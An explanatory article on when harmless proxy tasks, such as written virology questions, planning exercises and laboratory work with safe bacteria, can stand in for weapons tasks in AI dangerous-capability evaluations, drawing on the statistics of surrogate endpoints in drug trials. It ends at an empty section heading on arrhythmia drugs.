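# When harmless proxy tasks can stand in for dangerous capabilities in AI evaluations

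## Proxy tasks in AI testing and surrogate endpoints in medicine

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, checking for harms that include cyberattacks and the making of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Few people have the knowledge and hands-on skill to make a biological weapon, but a chatbot that explains, plans and corrects mistakes might enable more people to make one.

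Test results affect which safeguards developers apply to their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by international experts, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, although its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's danger threshold. Anthropic has since promised at least the same level of protection for any model that reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy.

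The most direct way to test whether a model helps people make a biological or chemical weapon would be to give them the model, ask them to make the weapon, and count how many succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that running such a study, or publishing its results, could breach national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The results might also be dangerous to share, and any participant who succeeded would have made a weapon.

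Evaluators therefore run a harmless *proxy task* and use the result to draw a conclusion about a dangerous *target task*, which they may not run. For example, making a pharmaceutical can stand in for making a chemical weapon, and growing low-risk bacteria can stand in for growing a pathogen. Whether the conclusion holds for the target task is a separate question, and medical researchers have debated a very similar one for decades.

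### Three kinds of biological proxy

The cheapest proxy is a written question put to the model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, contains questions about problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. In one common format, the model has to pick out all the true statements from a list of four to ten. Human experts answered the same questions, and OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of them. A developer can repeat a test like this for every new model because it needs no laboratory or volunteers. But no user takes part, so a high score shows only that the right answer is available to somebody who knows what to ask and can recognise a good reply.

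Other evaluators run *uplift trials*, in which people with and without access to an AI model attempt the same task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices used several leading models, and others used ordinary internet search with Google's AI summaries removed.

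Planning exercises are also proxy tasks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to write a plan as an imagined attacker. For the biological scenarios, they recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group wrote plans without the model and revised them with it the next day, a second worked without it throughout, and a third had it from the start. This let the researchers separate the model's help in starting a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

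Laboratory work with harmless materials is the most realistic proxy, and the most expensive. The largest public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 novices spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The participants got objectives and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. They still didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was more limited still. Its participants had about three days to put a gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into bacteria, using either ChatGPT and the internet or the internet alone, and an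 expert gave brief guidance when they got stuck.

The planning exercise and the laboratory trial are realistic in different ways, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Participants in the planning exercise work on the dangerous subject itself but do no laboratory work. The laboratory trial tests whether novices can do the physical work, using a harmless substitute and materials that are provided. A model could therefore help a great deal with planning and very little with laboratory work, or the reverse, without either result being wrong.

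### The same substitution in medicine

Drug trials also replace the thing that matters with something easier to measure. A trial's *true endpoint* measures whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure, such as a blood value, that researchers use in its place. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, add that there should be scientific evidence for expecting the surrogate to predict the treatment's effect on the patient's actual benefit or harm. They also list "proxy" as another name for a surrogate endpoint.

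Blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke is the textbook case. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomized trials with 344,716 participants. About 4% had a stroke during a typical follow-up of four years, so a trial has to follow about 25 people for four years to observe one stroke. A nurse can measure the blood pressure of all 25 in an afternoon. In the same data, lowering systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) by 5 millimetres of mercury cut the risk of stroke by 13%. The FDA, the US drug regulator, notes that many trials have shown this link with a range of drugs. The maker of a new blood pressure drug can therefore run a smaller, shorter trial that measures blood pressure, and rely on the established link to infer the effect on stroke.

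The FDA approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, according to its page *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*. The agency warns on the same page that even a well-tested surrogate can mislead in a new setting, usually because the drug has other effects that the surrogate does not capture. Blood pressure also has limits as a surrogate, although *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the closest thing medicine has to a "gold standard".

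Side by side, the two fields look like this:

| | Drug trial | AI uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A drug | Access to an AI model |
| Person | A patient | A participant, often a novice |
| Comparison group | Placebo or another treatment | The internet without AI |
| Surrogate | Blood pressure | Result on the proxy task |
| True endpoint | Survival, or freedom from stroke | Success at the target task |

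Written questions put to a model alone do not fit the table, because there is nobody in the "person" row. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls such tests "in-vitro evaluations", and their results are more like a drug's effect on cells in a dish than its effect on a patient's blood pressure. The comparison group also differs from its counterpart in a drug trial. There is no placebo for a chatbot, as Zhang and colleagues remark, so participants always know which group they are in. It is also hard to keep the comparison group away from AI for two months. Of the 76 people whom Hong and colleagues assigned to the internet alone, four admitted to occasional use of AI tools.

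### Uplift and the two inferences

*Uplift* is the difference between what people can do with an AI model and what people can do with only the usual resources, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who could have found the textbook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word suggests an improvement, or at least an increase. Here the term also covers no change and a change for the worse.

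Suppose an evaluator recruits 200 novices for a harmless laboratory task. Half get the internet and an AI model, and half get the internet alone. Ten people succeed without the model and twenty succeed with it. The *risk ratio* is the success rate with AI access divided by the success rate without it:

20% ÷ 10% = 2

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it hindered people. The 95% confidence interval around this ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from just under 1 to about 4. This means that even 200 people are not quite enough to tell a doubling from no effect.

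Even if the doubling is not due to chance, any conclusion about the dangerous task is an inference, because nobody in the trial attempted that task. An evaluator who concludes that the model poses the threat because it did well on the proxy is making a *rule-in inference*. If the two groups had tied at ten successes each, the evaluator might have concluded that the model does not pose the threat, which is a *rule-out inference*.

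Suppose the target task consists of the proxy task plus one further step that the trial left out. The risk ratio for the target is then the ratio for the proxy multiplied by the ratio for the missing step among people who complete the proxy. If the model doubles success on the proxy from 10% to 20%, and one in fifty of the people who get that far can manage the missing step with or without the model, success on the target rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. The ratio is still 2, but far fewer people succeed than the trial suggested. If nobody can manage the missing step, the doubling on the proxy adds no threat, and the rule-in inference fails. The rule-out inference fails if the model makes no difference on the proxy but triples people's chances at the missing step, because the ratio measured in the trial is 1 when the true ratio is 3. Actual proxies differ from their targets in more ways than a missing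 step.

Published uplift figures also need careful interpretation. Vaccaro and colleagues define an uplift ratio as performance with AI divided by performance without it, where performance can mean accuracy, speed or a quality score. Doubling the score that experts give a written plan need not double the chance that the plan would work. The ratio also becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, which they propose to treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. That is sensible if the zero is reliable, but in a trial with ten people in each group, one lucky success with AI and none without it would trigger the same warning.

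### Where the medical comparison is imperfect

Medicine can, at least in principle, check its surrogates against the outcomes they are meant to predict, such as strokes. The FDA approves some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, then requires the manufacturer to confirm the benefit in later trials. Weapons evaluations can't include a similar check, because measuring success at the target task is forbidden. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating proxies by measuring uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks and seeing how well one predicts the other. For weapons, both tasks in each pair would have to be safe. Applying the results to weapons would therefore still rest on an assumption, though perhaps a better-informed one.

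A second difference is that attackers, unlike patients at risk of a stroke, are trying to bring about the outcome that the test is meant to predict. They can choose a route, give it up if it fails, switch to another model or find a collaborator. The risk so depends on the easiest route open to a determined person, which the average result of volunteers on one fixed route may not reveal. Evaluators therefore need a *threat model*, which states who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what broad route. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to track the company's threat model more closely.

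The volunteers may also get less out of the model than an attacker would. *Elicitation*, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, has no close counterpart in a trial where every patient takes the same pill. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some participants hardly used the models, and 40% never showed them a picture of their work. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help. The researchers caution against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result could also overstate what an attacker would achieve, because an attacker has to find equipment and materials and avoid attention, and the volunteers did not.

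Finally, AI models can be replaced during a single trial, while a drug stays the same for decades. The blood pressure trials in the collection that Adler and colleagues drew on appeared between 1972 and 2013, and a tablet from the earliest of them contains the same molecule today. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025, and by the end of August their participants had received two newer models, one of them in the last week. The paper came out the following February. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to close the gap by forecasting a new model's uplift from its scores on written tests, and to save human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast looks alarming. That would be much faster, but it would make the written test a surrogate for the proxy trial, which is already a surrogate for the target task, and the link between the written test and the proxy trial would be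 estimated from older models.

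## What makes a surrogate valid: the statistical criteria

A surrogate can predict the true endpoint well and still give the wrong answer about a treatment. In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 patients have an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia. The risk of dying during the trial is 5% for patients whose arrhythmia subsides and 10% for the rest. Half the patients get no drug, and the arrhythmia subsides in 50% of them. The other half get a drug that raises this share to 90%. But the drug also damages the heart, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

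| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia subsides | 500 patients, 25 deaths (5%) | 900 patients, 90 deaths (10%) |
| Arrhythmia persists | 500 patients, 50 deaths (10%) | 100 patients, 15 deaths (15%) |
| All | 1,000 patients, 75 deaths | 1,000 patients, 105 deaths |

In both arms, patients whose arrhythmia subsides die less often than the others, so a doctor could rightly use the heartbeat to judge which patients are in danger. The drug also improves the heartbeat. Yet it raises deaths from 75 to 105. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) called this a *surrogate paradox*, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the true endpoint, yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. Real arrhythmia drugs have misled doctors in this way.

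For AI evaluators, the more worrying paradox is the reverse, where a model could lower people's success on the harmless task but raise it on the dangerous one.

Statisticians have proposed several criteria for telling good surrogates from bad ones, often to address weaknesses in earlier criteria. Their formulas use Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. In an uplift trial, Z is access to the AI model, S is the result on the proxy task, and T would be success at the target task.

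### Prentice's conditions

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a definition that he himself called "rather restrictive". A surrogate has to provide a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint at all. If f stands for a probability distribution and the upright bar means "given", the definition is:

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

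Under this definition, a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged also leaves the true endpoint unchanged, and vice versa. If a proxy task met this definition, a tie between the two groups on the proxy would guarantee a tie on the target, which is what a rule-out inference requires.

Prentice also gave conditions that researchers can check against trial data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write them as follows:

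- The treatment affects the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T)
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S)
- The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T)
- The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Full capture, the condition at the end of the list, is the demanding one. It means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient got adds nothing to the prognosis. To see why this matters, split the true endpoint up by the value of the surrogate and add up over all the values:

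f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S, Z) × f(S | Z)

Under full capture, the first factor on the right does not depend on the treatment. If the treatment does not change the surrogate either, nothing on the right depends on the treatment, so the treatment can't have changed the true endpoint. The arrhythmia drug meets every condition except full capture. Among patients whose arrhythmia subsides, 5% die without the drug and 10% die with it.

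Buyse and Molenberghs applied the conditions to a trial in which 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, which gradually takes away sight, got either interferon-alpha or a placebo. The true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart at one year, and the surrogate was the loss of at least two lines at six months. The drug turned out to be harmful, since 54% of patients on interferon had lost at least three lines at one year, against 38% on placebo. The surrogate strongly predicted the true endpoint. Patients who had lost at least two lines at six months had 19 times the odds of having lost at least three at one year.

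After adjustment for the surrogate, interferon still multiplied the odds of the bad outcome by 1.44, but this remaining effect was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). This doesn't show that the surrogate captured the whole effect, because a trial with 190 patients could easily have missed a sizeable remaining effect. As Buyse and Molenberghs point out, a trial can show that a surrogate is poor but can't confirm that it is good, since that would mean proving that an effect is exactly zero. Rule-out inferences in AI evaluation have the same problem, because they also start from a failure to find a difference.

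The conditions also validate a surrogate for only one treatment, so a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for the next. In AI evaluation, every new model is a new treatment, so a proxy task validated on one model may not be valid for another.

Even full capture is enough only when the surrogate has two possible values, such as success and failure. Buyse and Molenberghs show this with invented data in which the surrogate has three grades, and 20%, 50% and 80% of people in the low, middle and high grades reach the true endpoint. The treatment moves 200 of 500 people out of the middle grade, half down and half up. The treatment therefore changes the surrogate, and full capture holds, but 56% of people reach the true endpoint in both arms.

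If the chance of success rises less evenly from grade to grade, the average grade can fall while the expected number of successes rises. Suppose that nobody with a low grade on a proxy would succeed at the target task, but 1% of those with a middle grade and 10% of those with a high grade would. If 100 novices without an AI model all get the middle grade, about one of them would succeed at the target task. Now suppose that a model confuses 60 of them, who drop to the low grade, and helps the other 40 reach the high grade. The average grade falls, but the expected number of successes rises from one to four. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that the model hinders people.

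Only one of Prentice's conditions, that the treatment affects the surrogate, doesn't involve the true endpoint, so an ordinary uplift trial can check it. Checking the others would require people with and without the model to attempt the dangerous task, so for a weapon these data can't exist. Researchers could check all the conditions on two harmless tasks by treating one as the true endpoint, but the result would apply only to that pair of tasks and that model.

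### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin replaced the yes-or-no condition of full capture with a measure of degree. Let β be the effect of the treatment on the true endpoint, and β′ the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. The *proportion explained* is:

PE = (β − β′) ÷ β

If the surrogate captures the whole treatment effect, no effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate, so β′ is 0 and the proportion explained is 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for this proportion was above a chosen level, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

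For the eye trial, Buyse and Molenberghs estimated that the surrogate explained a proportion of 0.45 of the drug's effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. They calculated that the same pattern of results in 1,900 patients would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75, which is at least narrow enough to show that the surrogate misses part of the effect.

The proportion explained can also fall below zero or above one, a sign that it is not really a proportion. The arrhythmia drug raises the overall risk of death by 3 percentage points. Among patients with the same arrhythmia status, whether present or absent, it raises the risk by 5 points. The proportion explained is therefore (3 − 5) ÷ 3, or −67%. The drug lowers the risk by 2 points through its effect on the heartbeat and raises it by 5 points by damaging the heart, and a single ratio hides these opposing effects.

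MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) report in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that the interval is wide unless the treatment's effect on the true endpoint is more than four times its standard error. For an AI model that doubles people's success rate from 10% to 20%, reaching that threshold takes roughly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as took part in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Buyse and Molenberghs add that anyone who has measured the effect on the true endpoint this precisely no longer needs a surrogate. Nobody can measure that effect when the true endpoint is a weapon, and although researchers could measure it using two harmless tasks, that would be an expensive way to learn about a single model.

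### Principal stratification

Prentice's conditions and the proportion explained both involve comparing patients who have the same surrogate value but got different treatments. These patients may differ in other ways. In the arrhythmia trial, arrhythmia subsided in 500 untreated patients and 900 treated patients, but 400 of the treated patients needed the drug for this to happen. If people who recover without the drug are healthier to begin with, the comparison mixes the drug's effect with differences in the patients' initial health, even though the trial was randomized.

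Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way round this in 2002, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe in their review of the field. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, one with the treatment and one without it, although the trial reveals only one of them. *Principal stratification* means sorting patients by the pair of values. Since neither value depends on the arm that the patient happened to land in, comparisons within a group remain fair. If the arrhythmia drug never brings back an arrhythmia that would have subsided, there are three groups:

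| Arrhythmia subsides | Patients per 1,000 | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 500 | 25 | 50 |
| Only with the drug | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Never | 100 | 10 | 15 |

All 30 extra deaths are among patients whose heartbeat the drug did not change. This violates what Frangakis and Rubin call *causal necessity*, the requirement that a treatment can affect the true endpoint only in people whose surrogate it also affects. They call S a *principal surrogate* if, among people whose surrogate value would be the same under either treatment, the true endpoint does not depend on the treatment. They also want the surrogate to predict the true endpoint well in a later study that measures only the surrogate.

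Researchers can't observe which group a patient belongs to. If a patient takes the drug and the arrhythmia subsides, that patient could belong to the first or second row of the table, so researchers have to rely on assumptions. The criterion also doesn't limit what happens to people whose surrogate does change. A drug could cure the arrhythmia of 400 patients and kill many of them without violating causal necessity, and Chen, Geng and Jia show that the surrogate paradox can occur with a principal surrogate too.

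Even with harmless tasks, an evaluator can't observe both of a novice's potential results, because someone who has attempted a task with a model is no longer a novice when they try it without one. The idea is still useful for finding the weak point in a rule-out inference, which assumes that a model that doesn't change someone's proxy result won't help them with the dangerous task either. A trained biologist who grows harmless bacteria equally well with and without a model might still benefit from its help with planning.

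### Evidence from many trials

After criticizing the proportion explained, Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing it with two quantities. The first is the association between the surrogate and the true endpoint among patients in the same arm. In the eye trial, this association was strong and fairly precisely estimated, with an odds ratio of 18.5 and an interval from 8.9 to 38.8. The second is the *relative effect*, β ÷ α, which divides the treatment's effect on the true endpoint by its effect on the surrogate. Interferon's estimated effects on the two endpoints were almost the same, so the ratio was 0.94, but the interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The data from these 190 patients were therefore good evidence about whose sight would fail, but very poor evidence about how well the surrogate would predict a drug's effect.

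A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would still provide only one ratio for one drug. To predict the effect of the next drug, researchers have to know whether the ratio stays the same from drug to drug. Buyse, Molenberghs and others therefore moved on to collections of trials in 2000. In each trial i, they model both endpoints for every patient:

S = aᵢ + αᵢ Z + error

T = bᵢ + βᵢ Z + error

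The squared correlation between the two errors is the individual-level R², which measures the *individual-level association*. It is high if patients who do better than expected on the surrogate also do better than expected on the true endpoint. The trial-level R² measures the *trial-level association*. In its simplest form, it is the squared correlation between the two treatment effects across trials:

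R² (trial) = Cov(α, β)² ÷ (Var(α) × Var(β))

If each trial is a dot on a graph, with the effect on the surrogate along the bottom and the effect on the true endpoint up the side, a value near 1 means the dots lie close to a sloping line. The arrhythmia drug's trial would be far from any such line. A drug with the same effect on the heartbeat and no side effects would prevent 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, while the arrhythmia drug causes 30. Even so, patients' heartbeats could predict their survival equally well in the trials of both drugs.

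Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, describe a check that is repeated for every trial in turn. They leave out the trial's effect on the true endpoint, predict it from that trial's surrogate results and all the other trials, and see whether the real result falls within the predicted range. If there are too few trials, researchers can sometimes treat the hospitals within one large trial as separate units. The eye trial had 36 centres, but each had only 2 to 18 patients, according to Molenberghs (2022) in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*.

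The German health technology institute IQWiG has set cut-offs for how high the trial-level R² must be, but Weir and Taylor think that context should matter as well. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, report two objections from Gail and colleagues. The first is that R² never reaches 1 in practice, and it is unclear how much lower it can acceptably be. The second is that when R² is below 1, some uncertainty about the true endpoint remains even if the new trial measures the surrogate without error. So, unlike a bigger trial of the true endpoint, a bigger trial of the surrogate eventually stops reducing that uncertainty.

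Medicine can build up the necessary collection of trials gradually. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) encourages trial teams to consider recording the outcome that matters even when their trial is too small to draw conclusions about it, partly because later validation depends on such data. Weapons-related uplift trials cannot add to such a collection because they cannot record the outcome that matters.

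Even so, of the criteria so far, this is the one that evaluators could best imitate with harmless tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to measure uplift on many pairs of tasks is a version of it. The same people do not have to attempt both tasks, because only the average effects are compared. But evaluators would need many models or task pairs, with two trials for each. If the trials involved laboratory work at the scale of Hong and colleagues' study, the first models would be long out of date before the last trial ended. Written exercises would be much quicker, but evaluators could learn little about hands-on work from a link between two written exercises.

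### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse offered a more practical measure in 2006. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can confidently predict some effect on the true endpoint. They find it by looking for the point where the lower limit of the prediction reaches zero:

predicted effect on T − z × standard error of the prediction = 0

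Here z depends on the chosen confidence level, and is about 1.96 for the usual 95%. The result is in the units of the surrogate, so a doctor can judge whether any realistic drug would reach it. If a blood pressure drug had to lower pressure by more than any drug ever has, blood pressure would be useless as a surrogate, whatever its R².

Suppose earlier trials on pairs of harmless tasks showed that each 10-percentage-point gain in success on the proxy predicts a 4-point gain on the other task, and that any such prediction has a margin of error of 6 points. A model would have to raise success on the proxy by more than 15 points before an evaluator could be confident of any uplift on the other task, because a 15-point gain predicts an uplift of 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, which only equals the margin of error.

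A rule-out inference depends on the upper limit instead. If the evaluator can tolerate up to 8 points of uplift on the other task, the model may raise proxy success by at most 5 points, since 0.4 × 5 + 6 = 8. If the evaluator can tolerate only 5 points, the model fails even if it doesn't raise proxy success at all, because the upper limit is still 6 points. For weapons, the tolerable increase is presumably much smaller than 5 points, so the prediction would have to be very precise.

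To calculate such a threshold for a real weapons proxy, an evaluator would need the slope and the prediction error for the target task, which come from trial-level data that nobody can collect. The evaluator could still use figures from pairs of harmless tasks and state before the trial what result would count as reassuring. Readers could then at least see, and dispute, the assumption that those figures also hold for the weapons task.

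### Ruling out the paradox

None of these criteria fully protects against the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* makes this point about both main families of methods, those that trace the treatment's effect through the surrogate and those that compare treatment effects across trials. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test on observed data, but these conditions are little help if nobody has observed the outcome.

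Another approach uses background knowledge to answer three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, which MacCormick and colleagues describe. Might the treatment harm the true endpoint by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might something else explain why the surrogate and the true endpoint are correlated? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the true endpoint? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate is unlikely to mislead. If any answer is "perhaps", the surrogate may still be valid, but this approach can't provide that reassurance.

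Evaluators can ask these questions about a real weapons proxy because answering them does not require anyone to attempt the target task. For a rule-out inference, they have to reverse the first question and ask whether the model might *help* with the target in ways the proxy does not measure. For most proxies it might, since each leaves out part of the work. Patience or previous training could explain why the same people would do well at both tasks. A model might also help complete beginners with the proxy when only trained people could go on to the target, in which case a proxy trial would show uplift among people who pose little threat.

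### Trial-level validity in tests of AI products

Software companies have the same problem in a form they can study. They often change a chatbot's instructions or underlying model and test the new version offline, with another language model grading its answers. They care about what real users do, which they measure in an A/B test, a randomized experiment that shows the old version to some users and the new one to others. In a paper from Spotify, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) works out when a company may skip the A/B test. He treats each product change as a trial, the offline score as the surrogate and users' behaviour as the true endpoint.

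He distinguishes four claims that people may have in mind when they call a test valid. Each has a counterpart in biosecurity:

| Level | Claim about an AI product | Counterpart in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | The grader agrees with human graders | An automatic grader agrees with experts about a written plan |
| Whole systems | Models with higher scores are those people prefer | Models with higher virology scores are those that help novices more |
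| Individual | A user's result on the surrogate accounts for the effect on that user's outcome | A participant's proxy result accounts for the model's effect on that person's success at the target |
| Trial | Changes that raise the score more also improve the outcome more | Models that give more uplift on the proxy also give more on the target |

According to Schultzberg, most published checks of AI tests concern single outputs or whole systems. The decision to release a change, however, depends on the trial level.

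He also proves that a surrogate can be valid at the individual level without being valid at the trial level, and vice versa, by constructing an example of each. In one example, a change raises the surrogate by either 1 or 2 units. Within each trial, the outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate, so Prentice's conditions hold. But a coin toss decides whether the overall effect on the outcome is +1 or −1, so the effect on the surrogate gives the company no information about whether the change helps or harms.

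In the opposite construction, each change has the same average effect on the surrogate and on the outcome, so the effect on the surrogate gives the effect on the outcome exactly. But separate random noise affects the two, so the surrogate does not predict which users within an arm will do well, and Prentice's full capture fails. These constructions show that both cases are mathematically possible, but not how often either occurs. They mean that an evaluator can't establish trial-level validity by showing that people who are good at the proxy would also be good at the target. They also mean that a proxy can be useful even if it does not identify the individuals who would succeed.

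#### Noise and bias in the comparison

Suppose that a company has a record of past changes, with an offline result and an A/B test for each. Random error in both measurements makes the link look weaker than it is. The observed R² tends towards the true R² multiplied by two reliability ratios, each of which is the share of the variation in measured effects that reflects real differences between the changes. In Schultzberg's example, about a customer support chatbot, the ratio is 0.8 for the offline test and 0.5 for the A/B test, and the true R² is 0.6:

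0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that accepted the uncorrected 0.24 would give up on a fairly good surrogate. Subtracting the known measurement error before calculating the R² fixes this. The correction would matter a lot for uplift trials because they are small. If both reliability ratios were 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.15.

The correction works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. In his simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated R² from 0.60 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. A study validating a biosecurity proxy on pairs of harmless tasks could introduce such a correlation by having the same volunteers do both tasks to save money. If the group with the model happened to contain more talented people, it would do better on both tasks, and the proxy would look more valid than it is.

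Pooling different kinds of change can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change, each with an R² of zero. One class has low average effects on both measures and the other has high ones, so the pooled data have an R² of 0.81. He regards comparisons across models of very different ability as the extreme case. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so a strong correlation between two tests across several generations of models may reflect little more than that. A further problem for biosecurity is that the model that matters most is usually the newest one, which may differ from everything in the record.

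If a grader is biased, grading more answers only makes the wrong figure more precise. In Schultzberg's example, a grader recognizes good answers from the old version 90% of the time but those from the new version only 87% of the time, perhaps because of their style. A real improvement of 2 percentage points then appears as a decline of 0.25 points. The specialists in Amazon's planning study did not know which group had written each plan, but that would not fully protect against this bias if plans written with a model's help have a recognizable style.

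#### Decisions, and a real data set

Schultzberg uses the corrected figures to derive a rule with two thresholds. The upper one is a version of the surrogate threshold effect. For the support chatbot, the company can release a change without an A/B test if the offline score rises by at least 2.94 points, and drop it if the score falls by at least 3.02. The chance of being wrong about the direction of the effect is then at most 10%. The release threshold would be 4.84 points if the R² were 0.3, and 1.85 if it were 0.9. Even with an R² of 0.6, about four in five changes fall between the two thresholds and go to an A/B test, including any change that makes no difference to the offline score. An evaluator of weapons risks has no such test to use when a proxy result falls between the thresholds.

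He then applied the method to headline experiments by the website Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. After exclusions, he had 183 changes of headline, each from a separate experiment. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both measurements were fairly reliable, with ratios of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. Under the rule, all 183 changes needed an A/B test, because releasing a new headline without one required its rating to rise by 134 points on a scale that ends at 100.

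The exercise shows that a surrogate can be precise and still almost useless. A virology test with thousands of carefully checked questions could have the same defect, and no one could tell from its scores alone. But the exercise doesn't show that offline tests generally fail. The grader rated clarity, and one that rated how tempting the headlines were might have done better at predicting clicks. Each of the ten types of headline change also had only 9 to 27 cases, too few to detect or exclude a link within that type.

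#### The need for random audits

A rule that works at first can stop working later. Once a company releases changes based on their offline scores, it no longer measures how those changes affect users. Schultzberg simulated a company whose changes at some point began to raise the score without helping users. The share of released changes that did not help rose to 31%, three times the promised maximum. The company was still running A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but a statistical monitor on those tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96%.

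Evaluators can't audit a weapons proxy against its target in this way, but they could audit the link between written tests and human trials on harmless tasks. Given Schultzberg's simulation, the spot checks that Vaccaro and colleagues propose should include randomly chosen models with reassuring forecasts from the written tests, since those models would otherwise be released without a human trial.

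## Medical surrogates that misled regulators

By the mid-1990s, several drugs had improved a laboratory measurement but had either failed to help patients or killed some of them. *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) uses causal diagrams to show how this can happen. In the ideal case, the diagram is a single chain in which the disease changes the surrogate and the surrogate leads to the true endpoint. The treatment acts on that chain, so any treatment that improves the surrogate also improves the outcome.

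DeMets's lecture slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, reproduce the diagrams and list four ways in which a surrogate can fail:

- The surrogate is off the disease's causal path. A fever, for example, may show that a patient has pneumonia, but bringing down the fever does not cure the pneumonia.
- The disease harms patients by several paths, and the treatment acts only on the path that runs through the surrogate.
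- The surrogate is off the treatment's path, or is too insensitive to show the treatment's effect.
- The treatment does something to the patient that has nothing to do with the disease.

A surrogate that is off the disease's path, or on only one of several paths, makes a treatment look better than it is. In an AI evaluation, the same fault would produce a false alarm. A surrogate that is off the treatment's path can make a useful treatment look useless, which for a proxy task means false reassurance. Unrelated effects of the treatment can cause either error. The diagrams don't show which case applies. Determining that in advance takes knowledge of how the disease and the treatment work, which people in the cases below thought they had.

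### Surrogates that pointed the wrong way

#### Arrhythmia drugs

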